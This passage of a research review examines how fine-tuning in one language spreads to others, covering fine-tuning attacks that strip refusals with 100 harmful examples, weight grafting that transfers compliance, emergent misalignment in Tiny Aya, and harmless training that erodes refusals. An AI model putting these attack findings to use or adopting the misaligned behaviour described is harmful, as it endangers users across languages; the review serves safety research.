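Llama 3.1 8B answered 58.6% of the French questions correctly after fine-tuning on English and 66.0% after fine-tuning on French, counting answers in either language. But only 12% of the English-tuned model's correct answers were in French, compared with 88% of the French-tuned model's. If only French answers had counted, the models would have scored roughly 7% and 58%, and it would have looked as if almost nothing had transferred. Across all the models and languages, the share of correct answers given in the test language was 9 to 20% after English training and 77 to 97% after training in the test language.

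Before fine-tuning, 58% of the Llama model's correct answers to French questions were in French. Fine-tuning in English taught the model the quiz skill and also strengthened its habit of answering in English, and both carried over to questions in other languages.

The upper layers largely control that habit. Rahmati and colleagues retrained only the final layers of English-tuned models, roughly the last third to half, on another language. The models then answered in that language again, with accuracy close to that of a model trained fully in it. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, 200 examples per language were enough to raise the average ratio to about 87%.

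*LinguaMap* gave Qwen3 32B instructions in English and questions in other languages, and scored whether it answered in the language of the question. On a test of finding answers in a passage, it did so only 11% of the time. Fine-tuning only the last two layers raised this to 100% and barely changed the score for finding the right answer, which went from 52.7 to 53.5. Fine-tuning a random selection of layers raised the language rate to 98% but reduced the answer score to 1.1. The output language is therefore easy to change by training different sets of layers, but whether the model keeps its ability to find answers depends on which layers are trained.

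*LinguaMap* also reports that translations remained just as similar in the middle layers. Those layers were frozen and come before the ones that changed, so their states for a given prompt had to stay the same. The result is therefore not independent evidence.

### Strong transfer under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has produced much stronger transfer. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models, with up to eight billion weights each, separately in 11 languages on computer-generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and a program checked the answers. The training method, GRPO, then raised the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average. The table shows average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the types used in training.

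| Test language | Trained in the test language | Trained in the best other language | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 21.8 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 18.9 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 17.3 |

Training on Spanish, with no French examples, produced 96% of the improvement in French that training on French did. Transfer to Swahili, a low-resource language, was weaker but still large. The best substitute language produced 64% of the improvement, and English only 54%.

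Part of the Swahili advantage seems to come from practice with particular puzzles. On 30 puzzle types absent from training, Swahili results improved by 7.4 points after training in Swahili and by 6.6 after training in Bengali. The gap between Swahili and the best substitute language shrank from almost 12 points to less than one. The puzzles came from templates, so a model trained in Swahili may have learned their Swahili wording as well as how to solve them.

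These experiments differ from mOthello in several ways. All the figures above come from models that also received a reward for reasoning in English. On questions in languages absent from their training, these models wrote about 90% of their reasoning in English, whatever the language. Reasoning in English resembles the common output vocabulary in mOthello, since improving it can help with questions in every language the model can read. But it can't fully explain the gains, because models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the prompt scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, on average, in the languages they had trained on.

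The models also had different starting points. The Othello models had to learn about kinds of games they had never seen, but GRPO can only reinforce a correct solution that the model has already produced, and Dobler and colleagues had excluded puzzles that Qwen3 14B failed on all eight attempts. Their models had also learned from large amounts of natural text in many languages. The reward depended mainly on the final answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of an example. No experiment here varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

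Weak ability in the test language could also limit transfer. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, compared models on matched mathematics problems in 15 languages. They estimate that a model with 32 billion weights performs about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. The differences between languages appeared mostly in the later steps of a solution. A model can thus interpret a problem correctly in a low-resource language and still fail to complete the solution.

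Transfer can be good on average even when performance on some tasks falls sharply. Qwen3 4B improved on the puzzles, but its accuracy on hard mathematics fell by an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly prevented these losses. In other runs, training Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu severely damaged their performance on unseen tasks with English content, but not in the training language. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the size of any single loss is uncertain.

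### From a shared concept to a shared trait

Arguments about safety often rely on the same inference as arguments about skills. If a model uses one internal concept of a harmful request for all languages, then training it to refuse such requests in English should make it refuse them in Swahili, and training it to comply with them in Spanish should make it comply in every language.

But even if the model uses such a concept to decide whether to refuse, fine-tuning on compliant Spanish answers could weaken the concept's effect on refusal in every language, or only make the opening words of a compliant Spanish answer more likely. Finding the concept in the model's internal state, or even showing that the original model uses it, does not show which change fine-tuning made.

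mOthello may nevertheless be a poor guide to how often such traits transfer. A model that already knows how to answer a harmful request needs no new skill in order to comply, only a greater tendency to do so. That is closer to the reinforcement learning experiments, where training strengthened what models could already do, and to the habit of answering in English, which transferred although nobody wanted it. The inference is thus unreliable as a reassurance about safety training and equally unreliable as a prediction that harm will spread. A developer who needs to know whether English refusal training protects Swahili users has to test the fine-tuned model on Swahili requests, and has to score refusals and compliant answers in whatever language they come.

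## Harmful training in one language, tested in others

Two research groups have trained models to misbehave in one language and tested them in others. One trained models to comply with harmful requests, and the compliance spread to every test language. The other induced emergent misalignment in English, and the misalignment also spread to every test language, but was stronger in some than in others. Neither group used contrast data, so the training sets did not specify how far the misbehaviour should spread.

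### Compliance after 100 examples

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on sets of 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, each set in a single language. They took the examples from an English collection, which they machine-translated into Italian, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Russian, Arabic and Tagalog. They tested the models in all nine languages on two other sets of harmful requests, one of 315 and one of about 1,000.

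They measured the violation rate, the share of answers that two automated judges both labelled harmful. Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms, but it also misses harm in languages that either judge handles poorly. The table gives rates for models trained on English, taken from the published version (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2025).

| Test language | Qwen2, before | Qwen2, after | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after |
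|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 1.3% | 60.0% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 1.0% | 58.4% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 59.7% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 0.3% | 55.2% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 9.5% | 57.4% |

In Llama, transfer was almost complete. In Qwen2 it was weaker for some languages: the violation rate rose by 31 points in Bengali, about 61% of the rise in English. Training in other languages also led to high violation rates in the training language and in all the others. Qwen2 trained on Chinese produced more violations in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if the behaviour were tied to the training language. Poppi and colleagues suggest that Chinese training may have left more of the original safeguards intact in Chinese, or that the judges may be more sensitive in some languages than in others.

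Qwen2's rate could also be lower in Bengali because the model is weaker in that language. On a multilingual test of general knowledge, its Bengali score fell from 50.5% to 42.0% after training in English, while its English score rose from 67.3% to 69.5%. Poppi and colleagues say the models keep their multilingual ability, which is fair for most of the languages but not for Bengali. The Bengali score fell to almost the same level after training in Italian or Chinese, so the loss doesn't seem to depend on the training language.

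A garbled answer to a harmful request is neither a violation nor a refusal. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, volunteers gave Tiny Aya harmful prompts that mixed languages within a sentence, such as English with Hindi. Before any fine-tuning, a test that sorted answers only into safe and unsafe would have rated 96% of them safe, but the model refused only 66% of the time. In about 30% of cases it was confused, for example answering in the wrong language or treating the request as a translation exercise. Prompts in a single language may cause less confusion, but a low violation rate in Bengali is still not good evidence that the model kept refusing in that language after fine-tuning.

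Poppi and colleagues also began every training dialogue with the same system prompt, and they do not report comparing results with and without it. Their results show that compliance extended beyond the training language, but some of it could still depend on the system prompt.

### Which weights carry the change

Poppi and colleagues proposed that the models store safety information in a form independent of language. To look for it, they scored each weight by how much its change during fine-tuning affected the model's tendency to give harmful answers:

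$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\left(\theta_{\text{ft},i}-\theta_{\text{pre},i}\right)\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre},i}$ and $\theta_{\text{ft},i}$ are the values of weight $i$ before and after fine-tuning. $L(x)$ is the original model's loss on a harmful request $x$ with a compliant answer, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over such examples. The derivative measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight's change estimates how much that change affected the loss. For example, a weight that moves by 0.002 where the derivative is 10 scores 0.02, while a weight that moves by 0.01 where the derivative is 0.5 scores only 0.005.

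The researchers selected the 20% of weights with the highest scores, a selection called a mask, and copied them from the fine-tuned model into the original, a step called grafting. The grafted model had an English violation rate similar to that of the fully fine-tuned one. Choosing weights only by how much they had changed also worked, but required more of them.

The scoring examples can be in a different language from the training examples. If the model trained on English and the scoring examples are Italian, the mask picks out the changes from English training that matter most for harmful answers in Italian. Poppi and colleagues made masks for five languages in each trained model and measured what share of one mask's weights also appeared in another. Two random masks of this size would share 20% of their weights.

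| Model and training language | Overlap with masks for harmful examples in other languages | Overlap with mask for harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, English | 62–91% | 36% |
| Qwen2, Italian | 54–83% | 36% |
| Qwen2, Chinese | 50–85% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, English | 99% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, French | 67–69% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 67–71% | 51% |

The weight changes that matter for harmful answers in one language are therefore largely the same ones that matter in another. Some of this overlap comes from how the score is calculated. All the masks for one trained model use the same differences $\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}$, so a weight that changed a lot tends to score highly in every language. The harmless examples can correct for this only if their mask comes from the same trained model. Poppi and colleagues describe that mask as coming from harmless scoring examples,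 but elsewhere they describe comparing harmful with harmless fine-tuning, which would involve two different sets of weight changes.

The masks for harmful examples might also overlap because the examples shared topics and a style of answer, whether or not those answers were harmful. The harmful examples in every language were translations from one collection, while the harmless ones came from another. Comparing masks for the same harmless examples in several languages would have shown how much overlap translation alone produces.

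For English-trained Llama, the overlap was 98.9% with each of French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog. Poppi and colleagues attribute the high figure to Llama models representing concepts in a form close to English, citing evidence from Wendler and colleagues. If that were the reason, the overlap should be higher for French than for Tagalog, so the identical figures may come from the scoring procedure instead.

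In English-trained Qwen2, 45.8% of each mask was common to all five languages. Poppi and colleagues compare this with the 36.2% overlap for harmless examples, but that figure involves only two masks. Five random masks would have $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, of each mask in common, so the five-way overlap is further above chance than their comparison suggests.

### What grafting adds, and what freezing takes away

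Overlap shows where the important changes are, but not whether they do the same job in each language. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines location and function separately. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Qwen model three times and found three attention heads, parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, that appeared to matter in all three versions. When they swapped those heads' activations between versions, the activations only partly substituted for one another, so the heads' functions were similar but not identical.

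Poppi and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence by grafting. They copied only the weights common to all five masks from each English-trained model into the original. Violation rates rose in every language they tested, by about 37% to 70% of the rise from full fine-tuning. Grafting weights chosen with harmless examples left the models safe.

They also inserted the shared Llama weights into a version of the model that other developers had adapted to Turkish. Its violation rate in Turkish rose from 2.9% to 19.4%, even though Turkish had not been used to find the weights. The same weight changes can therefore make a model comply with harmful requests in several languages.

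It is less certain that the original model keeps its safeguards in those weights. Poppi and colleagues froze the shared weights and repeated the fine-tuning, then located and grafted a new set. The formula guarantees that the two sets have no weights in common, because a frozen weight does not change and so scores zero. But grafting the new set had nearly the same effect, with violation rates in English of 30.5% for Qwen2 and 37.7% for Llama, compared with 31.7% and 38.1% for the old set. Changing the original set was therefore sufficient but not necessary to weaken refusals, so a developer cannot protect a model merely by freezing that set.

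Later work has looked more directly for safety components that languages share. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small set of neurons that jointly regulate safe behaviour across languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports sparse, multi-layer pathways that carry safety from high-resource languages to others.

But the amount of sharing varies with depth. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared safety-related internal features across languages in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two languages share divided by the number that appear in either. The index was at most 0.096 in the early layers. For Llama and Gemma, sharing peaked in the middle layers, but the safety signals were strongest in later layers, where English shared the least. In Llama's late layers, the index for English was at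 most 0.033. These low values are compatible with the 99% overlap in English-trained Llama, because the masks show which weights fine-tuning changed, while the index compares features the model uses. However, they make "language-agnostic" too strong a description of how the model handles safety as a whole.

### Emergent misalignment in Tiny Aya

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, the 2026 workshop study of English-trained Tiny Aya models, tested for a broader kind of misbehaviour. It tested the models in English, Portuguese, Yoruba, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Hausa. These eight languages span several families and scripts, and the amount of text available in each varies widely.

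*Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), from the models' developer, Cohere, reports that the strength of transfer varies significantly between language pairs. Neither account gives a rate for each language, so it isn't clear whether the weakest transfer is near Qwen2's 61% in Bengali or near zero.

The simplest explanation for why transfer was strongest where representations overlapped most with the shared misalignment direction is geometric. Suppose English training adds a vector $c\,d$ to the model's internal state, where $d$ is the shared direction, of length one, and $c$ is the size of the change. Suppose also that misaligned answers in language $L$ depend on the component of the state along another direction of length one, $u_L$. Training then moves that component by

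$$c\,(d\cdot u_L) = c\cos(d,u_L)$$

If the cosine were 0.9 for Portuguese and 0.3 for Yoruba, the same internal change would push the model three times as hard in Portuguese as in Yoruba. Some sharing of this kind is plausible, because a separate project described by Cohere found that most of Tiny Aya's internal features are common to several languages and far fewer are specific to one language or script.

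However, the link between overlap and transfer is a correlation across eight languages, including the training language. In languages with more training text, the model's representations may be closer to the shared direction and its answers may be more fluent, which would make misalignment easier for a judge to recognise. Overlap and measured misalignment would then rise together even if neither caused the other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that the usual tests can count lost ability as misalignment, and that the rates they produce depend on the questions, judge and scoring threshold.

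The misalignment rate could even affect the measured overlap, instead of the reverse. A language with few misaligned answers gives a noisy estimate of its direction, and noise lowers the cosine. If the noise is perpendicular to the true direction and equal to it in length, an otherwise perfect match has a cosine of 0.71. With four times as many misaligned answers, the noise roughly halves and the cosine rises to 0.89. If the researchers estimated overlap from the misaligned answers in each language, this noise could explain some of the correlation.

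Removing the shared direction while the model answers in Portuguese and in Yoruba would be a better test. If the direction causes misalignment in both languages, removing it should reduce misalignment in both, and removing a random direction should not. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports successful tests of this kind across models fine-tuned on different datasets, but not across languages. It also reports that a rank-one adapter learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the main misalignment direction, yet the two had similar effects later in the computation. Misalignment in a language with little measured overlap could therefore depend on much of the same mechanism.

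### Losing a safeguard and gaining a disposition

The two experiments may mean that compliance with harmful requests spreads between languages more easily than emergent misalignment because it only requires the model to lose a safeguard. If several languages share a refusal mechanism, breaking it would remove the barrier in all of them to harmful answers the model could already give. Emergent misalignment requires the model to volunteer harm in reply to ordinary questions, which looks more like gaining a new disposition.

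A toy model of refusal shows how this could work. Suppose a model refuses a request in language $L$ when

$$g\,d_L > 1$$

where $d_L$ measures how strongly the model registers the request as harmful and $g$ is a link to refusal that all languages share. With $g=1$, a signal of 3 in English and 1.5 in Bengali, the model refuses in both. If English training cuts $g$ to 0.2, the products fall to 0.6 and 0.3, and the model complies in both. If English training instead raises the English signal to 5, Bengali gets no extra protection.

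Removing refusals in one language seems to carry over to other languages more than adding them does, although no experiment here compares the two in the same model with the same examples. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) taught refusal with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Training on English alone did not make the models safe in other languages, even for the kinds of harm covered in training. Poppi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that English refusal training carries over poorly to Chinese.

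The toy model also predicts that refusals will fail first where the harm signal is weakest. Cutting $g$ to 0.5 would remove refusal in Bengali but not in English. Yet after training in English, Qwen2's violation rate was lowest in Bengali. Qwen2 might have stopped refusing in Bengali but given answers too poor or confused to count as violations. Unless the scoring separates confusion from refusal, however, the result does not support the prediction.

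Refusal also seems to be shared across subjects. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, researchers removed refusals in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and found that the effect could spread to other areas among the seven they tested, which included privacy and bias. They call this emergent misalignment, but they measured it through refusals. The result is therefore consistent with the loss of a shared safeguard, but it is not evidence that the models had become inclined to offer harmful content unprompted.

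The evidence is weaker for the other half of the reading, that emergent misalignment adds something new. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared general misalignment with a version confined to the subject of the training data. The general version had lower loss, withstood disturbances better and had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. Soligo et al. obtained the narrow version by adding a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. These results suggest that general misalignment uses structure the original model already has.

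According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a feature associated with a toxic persona controls the behaviour most strongly, and fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restores alignment. A disposition that a model gains and loses this easily may also come from strengthening or weakening something already in the model. If so, the two traits need not differ much in how they spread between languages.

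The uneven transfer in Tiny Aya is inconclusive because the experiments differ in almost every other respect. The models differ in family and size, and the main test sets share only English and Hindi. Poppi and colleagues did not test Hausa or Yoruba, where compliance might also have spread less.

Raw misalignment rates are also hard to compare, because the choice of dataset can change them more than sixfold even in one language. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on harmful text reached 40% misalignment, compared with 6% for earlier models trained on insecure code. Dividing the rise in the test language by the rise in the training language gives a fairer measure, as with the 61% for Bengali.

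A direct test would induce both traits, misalignment and compliance with harmful requests, in the same original model. Researchers in the FAR.AI talk *Emergent Misalignment* have done part of this in English, comparing models trained on insecure code with models trained to accept harmful requests. A multilingual version would have to repeat each run several times. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up, and Cohere Labs found that harm in Tiny Aya rose sharply after 50 examples in one configuration but stayed lower in another. If the mechanism behind refusals is shared more widely across languages than the one behind misalignment, compliance should carry over to Hausa and Yoruba almost in full even where misalignment does not. If both traits are weaker in those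 languages by similar amounts, the model's command of the languages is the likelier explanation.

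## Harmless training in nine languages

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the training data is harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes similar damage from harmless training on new or invented languages. Hawkins and colleagues trained six small models on the same harmless examples in nine languages to find out whether the language of the data matters.

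They checked by hand that none of the 1,000 English examples touched on safety, then had them translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. In every example the model does what the user asks, so nothing in the data shows when it should refuse.

The examples are translations of one another, so their subject matter cannot explain differences between languages, as it might in ordinary multilingual data. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that ranks seemingly harmless examples by how much they are likely to damage safety. Models trained on the 20% of examples ranked least risky gave about 60% fewer harmful answers, on average, than models trained on a random selection.

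Hawkins and colleagues used two sizes each of Gemma 3 (1B and 4B), Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen3 (0.6B and 4B), where B means billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters for each model in each of the nine languages, with three random seeds and one or three passes through the data. That makes $6 \times 9 \times 3 \times 2 = 324$ fine-tuned models, and the six originals and 27 extra runs bring the total to 357. The results below are for one pass unless stated otherwise.

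The harmful requests came from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie et al., 2025), a set of 440 requests covering 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed machine translations of all the requests and rewrote the faulty ones. Each fine-tuned model then received the requests only in English and in its training language. A judge model decided whether each answer complied.

### Six models, several patterns

None of the training examples concerned safety, but Portuguese training made Gemma 3 4B comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance also rose sharply in other training languages. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in another language and barely changed after training in English. A developer who tested these models only in English would have found most of them at least as safe as the original.

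This looks like a trait tied to the training language, but the tests can't show how narrowly. Portuguese training might have raised compliance only in Portuguese, or in Spanish and Hindi as well, with English as the exception. Telling these apart would require a test in a third language.

In the smaller Gemma, by contrast, compliance rose steeply in both English and the training language for every language except Irish. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance in English always rose, while results in the training language were mixed. In the 3B version, compliance in English also rose after training in any language, but compliance in the training language rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. In Qwen3 0.6B, compliance fell in both tests for every language except Chinese.

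Hawkins and colleagues give exact rates for the smallest model in each family, in three training languages.

| Model | Training language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Training-language requests, before | Training-language requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | | |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
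| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | | |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Compliance in these models was not tied to the training language. Training in Hindi made Gemma 3 1B more compliant in English than training in English did. In Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi training raised compliance by 16 points in English and lowered it by 9 points in Hindi, so the harm appeared only in English, which was not in the training data.

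### Low starting rates and the two-thirds result

For their main comparison, Hawkins and colleagues divided each model's compliance rate after fine-tuning by its rate before. They then compared the ratio for a model trained and tested in, say, Hindi with the ratio for the same original model trained and tested in English. The non-English ratio was higher in two-thirds of cases. They call non-English training an amplifier and say it works in both directions, because where English training lowered compliance, mainly in the Qwen models, training in other languages often lowered it further.

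Starting rates are usually lower outside English, which inflates these ratios. Portuguese training raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance by nearly the same amount in English (41.8 points) and Portuguese (42.6 points), but the ratios are 2.4 and 3.4.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. When Gemma 3 1B was trained and tested in the same language, its compliance grew by a larger factor in Hindi (2.5) than in English (2.2), but by fewer percentage points (25 versus 35).

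Two-thirds is also only modestly more than the half or so of cases that chance would put above the English baseline if language made no difference. All eight comparisons for a given model share that baseline, so an unusually low English result would push all eight in the same direction. The comparison also changes the training and test languages together, so it cannot show which of them matters.

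Gemma 3 4B's compliance rose in the training language and generally fell in English. These changes have opposite signs on either measure, so they are better evidence of unevenness than the two-thirds figure.

### Better fluency or weaker refusals

As with Qwen2 in Bengali, a low compliance rate may reflect poor answers instead of refusals. Fine-tuning in Portuguese might improve a model's Portuguese enough to turn failed answers into harmful ones without changing its safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that something like this could explain low starting rates outside English.

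*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error could be. It tested models in seven African languages and separately scored "deflected" answers, which neither refuse nor comply. GPT-3.5 complied with 39.9% of harmful requests in English and 38.1% in the African languages, but its refusal rate fell from 56.3% to 17.8% and its deflection rate rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Compliance rates alone would make it seem equally safe in both. If further training improved the model's grasp of the African languages, compliance could rise steeply even if refusals did not fall.

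Measuring responses to harmless requests in the same language can help tell the two explanations apart. If fluency is the cause, the model should get better at answering those too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately in models without such fine-tuning. In low-resource languages, the models refused fewer harmful requests but still answered harmless ones, so general incapacity did not explain the gap.

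Hawkins and colleagues ran the comparison with harmless requests in English. Gemma 3 1B's compliance with them hardly changed, while its compliance with harmful ones more than doubled. Better English is unlikely to explain that, so the model's refusals must have weakened. There is no equivalent comparison for Gemma 3 4B in Portuguese. The nearest evidence is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on Wikipedia articles in each training language. It deviated consistently only for Irish. This is some evidence against a large gain in fluency, although predicting an encyclopedia article and answering a request are different skills.

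Llama's results fit the fluency explanation better. Hawkins and colleagues write that all their models support all nine languages, but *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's published description of the Llama 3.2 models, lists eight officially supported languages, of which the study included only English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. Llama 3.2 3B became more compliant when tested in its training language only in these four languages. Perhaps training weakened refusals in the other five too, but the model's answers in those languages were too poor to count as compliance. The 1B model is a counterexample, since it became less compliant in Hindi.

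Across the nine languages, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B also had larger increases for training languages with more online text, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The correlations in the other four models were weaker and could have been due to chance. One of the two stronger correlations could also have been due to chance, because Hawkins and colleagues calculated twelve in all.

### Collapse and capability

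Qwen3 0.6B's compliance with harmful requests in Hindi fell from 42.3% to 4.8%, but this does not show that the model became safer. It also complied with fewer harmless English requests after fine-tuning, which suggests that it was losing the ability to answer at all. Hawkins and colleagues extended training to five passes in a smaller set of runs, and compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero, which they also attribute to collapse.

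Collapse does not explain every drop in compliance among the Qwen models. Qwen3 4B complied with fewer harmless requests after training in Irish, Portuguese and Spanish, but not in every language. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights also complied with fewer harmful requests after training in English or Hindi with gentler settings, which should make collapse less likely.

To check for a general link between safety and ability, the researchers compared changes in English compliance with scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 1B tended to score higher where it complied more, and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern more weakly. Llama 3.2 1B became more compliant as its scores fell. In the remaining models, compliance generally fell while scores rose or held steady. A developer therefore cannot infer from a stable knowledge score that a model's refusals are intact.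 The result is less relevant to fluency, because a test of knowledge in English does not measure how well a model writes Portuguese.

### Translation before judging

The judge read answers in English, so a translation model first translated answers in the other languages. This choice is defensible because Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that translating before classifying works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) report describes choosing between translation and direct judging for each language, based on which did better on trial data.

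Reviewers checked 100 back-translations in each language. They rated 91 to 99% accurate in six languages but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. If the judge counted every mistranslated answer as a failure to comply, a true compliance rate of 40% would appear as about 38% in Portuguese, where 94% of translations were accurate, and about 30% in Irish. This would distort comparisons between languages, but the ratio of the compliance rate after training to the rate before would stay the same as long as the translator made errors equally often on both sets of answers. Translation errors alone are therefore unlikely to produce a fourfold rise in Portuguese.

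The reviewers checked the translations but not the judge's verdicts, and the judge can make mistakes even when a translation is good. Akinode and colleagues found that their judge agreed less with native speakers in lower-resource languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) concludes that model judges still need human oversight, especially for subtle harms.

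Another problem with Irish is that 17% of the sampled training examples were inaccurate translations, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Its exceptional results may reflect bad data as much as the language itself. Hawkins and colleagues also saw models answer English requests in their training language, but only in a small number of cases.

### How strongly the adapter acts

LoRA multiplies the adapter's contribution, $BAv$, by a constant, $\alpha/r$. Hawkins and colleagues set this constant to 8 for the main experiments, a strong setting meant to make the models adapt quickly to limited data. They repeated part of the study with a value of 2. After Portuguese training, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%, compared with a rise to 60.3% when the constant was 8.

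They conclude that the drift is not an artefact of the settings. That is right for Gemma but too general for Llama 3.2 1B. English training at the weaker setting moved Llama's English compliance from 34.5% to 35.0%, well within the sampling error of about two points for 440 requests. After Hindi training, its Hindi compliance rose slightly at the weaker setting, from 23.0% to 25.3%, but fell to 13.7% at the stronger one. The direction of the change can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to language.

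The study offers no principled way to choose between the two values, because the training data were not meant to teach any particular skill. For this reason, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety experiments should start from a specific capability goal. For example, a developer who wanted a model to translate recipes would train it until it translated them well, and the safety test would then apply to a model that someone might use.

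The weaker setting was also used for the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant in English after training in either English or Hindi, but English training had the larger effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi training had the larger effect at both settings, so the ranking of training languages differs even between models from the same developer.

### Drift in the internal state

Hawkins and colleagues also looked for an explanation inside the models. At each layer $\ell$, they took the direction $v_\ell$ from the average state for 44 harmless prompts to the average for 44 harmful ones, and measured how fine-tuning changed it:

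$$\Delta v_\ell = v_\ell^{\,\text{after}} - v_\ell^{\,\text{before}}$$

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every state, that vector cancels in the subtraction and $\Delta v_\ell$ is zero. The measure therefore reflects only changes in how the model separates harmful from harmless prompts. The researchers computed $\Delta v_\ell$ at a layer 80% of the way through each model, reduced it to the two directions along which the fine-tuned models varied most, and measured the distance from the original model.

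English training produced the largest drift in five of the six models, but it often left compliance closest to its original level. Small drifts went with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and with more compliance in both Llama models. Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B showed no consistent relationship between drift and compliance. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small drift leaves a model uncertain, and that its architecture determines whether it then refuses or complies by default.

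The analysis does not measure uncertainty, however, and the correlations rest on only nine points per model, one for each training language. English is an outlier, with a large drift and little change in compliance, and could by itself create much of the apparent relationship. Drift is also measured as a distance, which ignores direction, so a model that moves three units towards refusing has drifted as far as one that moves three units towards complying.

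Relying on a single layer is another weakness. Li and colleagues scaled each layer of Llama 3.1 8B up and down and counted how many answers to harmful requests remained safe. Layer 8 mattered in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 were especially important for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. A layer chosen because fine-tuned models diverge there may not be the one that controls refusal in a given language. Hawkins and colleagues also measured drift only with English prompts, so their measurements don't explain why Gemma 3 4B became more compliant in Portuguese.

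## Refusal and the assistant persona compared across languages

Hawkins and colleagues used only English when they measured how models separate harmful from harmless prompts. Researchers who extract a direction in each language can remove the direction found in one language while the model answers in another, and see whether the model still refuses.

### Finding a refusal direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a refusal direction in each of 14 languages, using a method that Arditi and colleagues had used in English. In each language they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and recorded the model's state at every layer and at several token positions just before the answer begins. For each combination of layer and position, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a candidate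 direction, the same calculation used for the misalignment direction described earlier.

To choose among the candidates, they removed each one from the model's states and checked how far a refusal score fell:

$$\text{score} = \log \sum_{t\in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t\notin R} p_t$$

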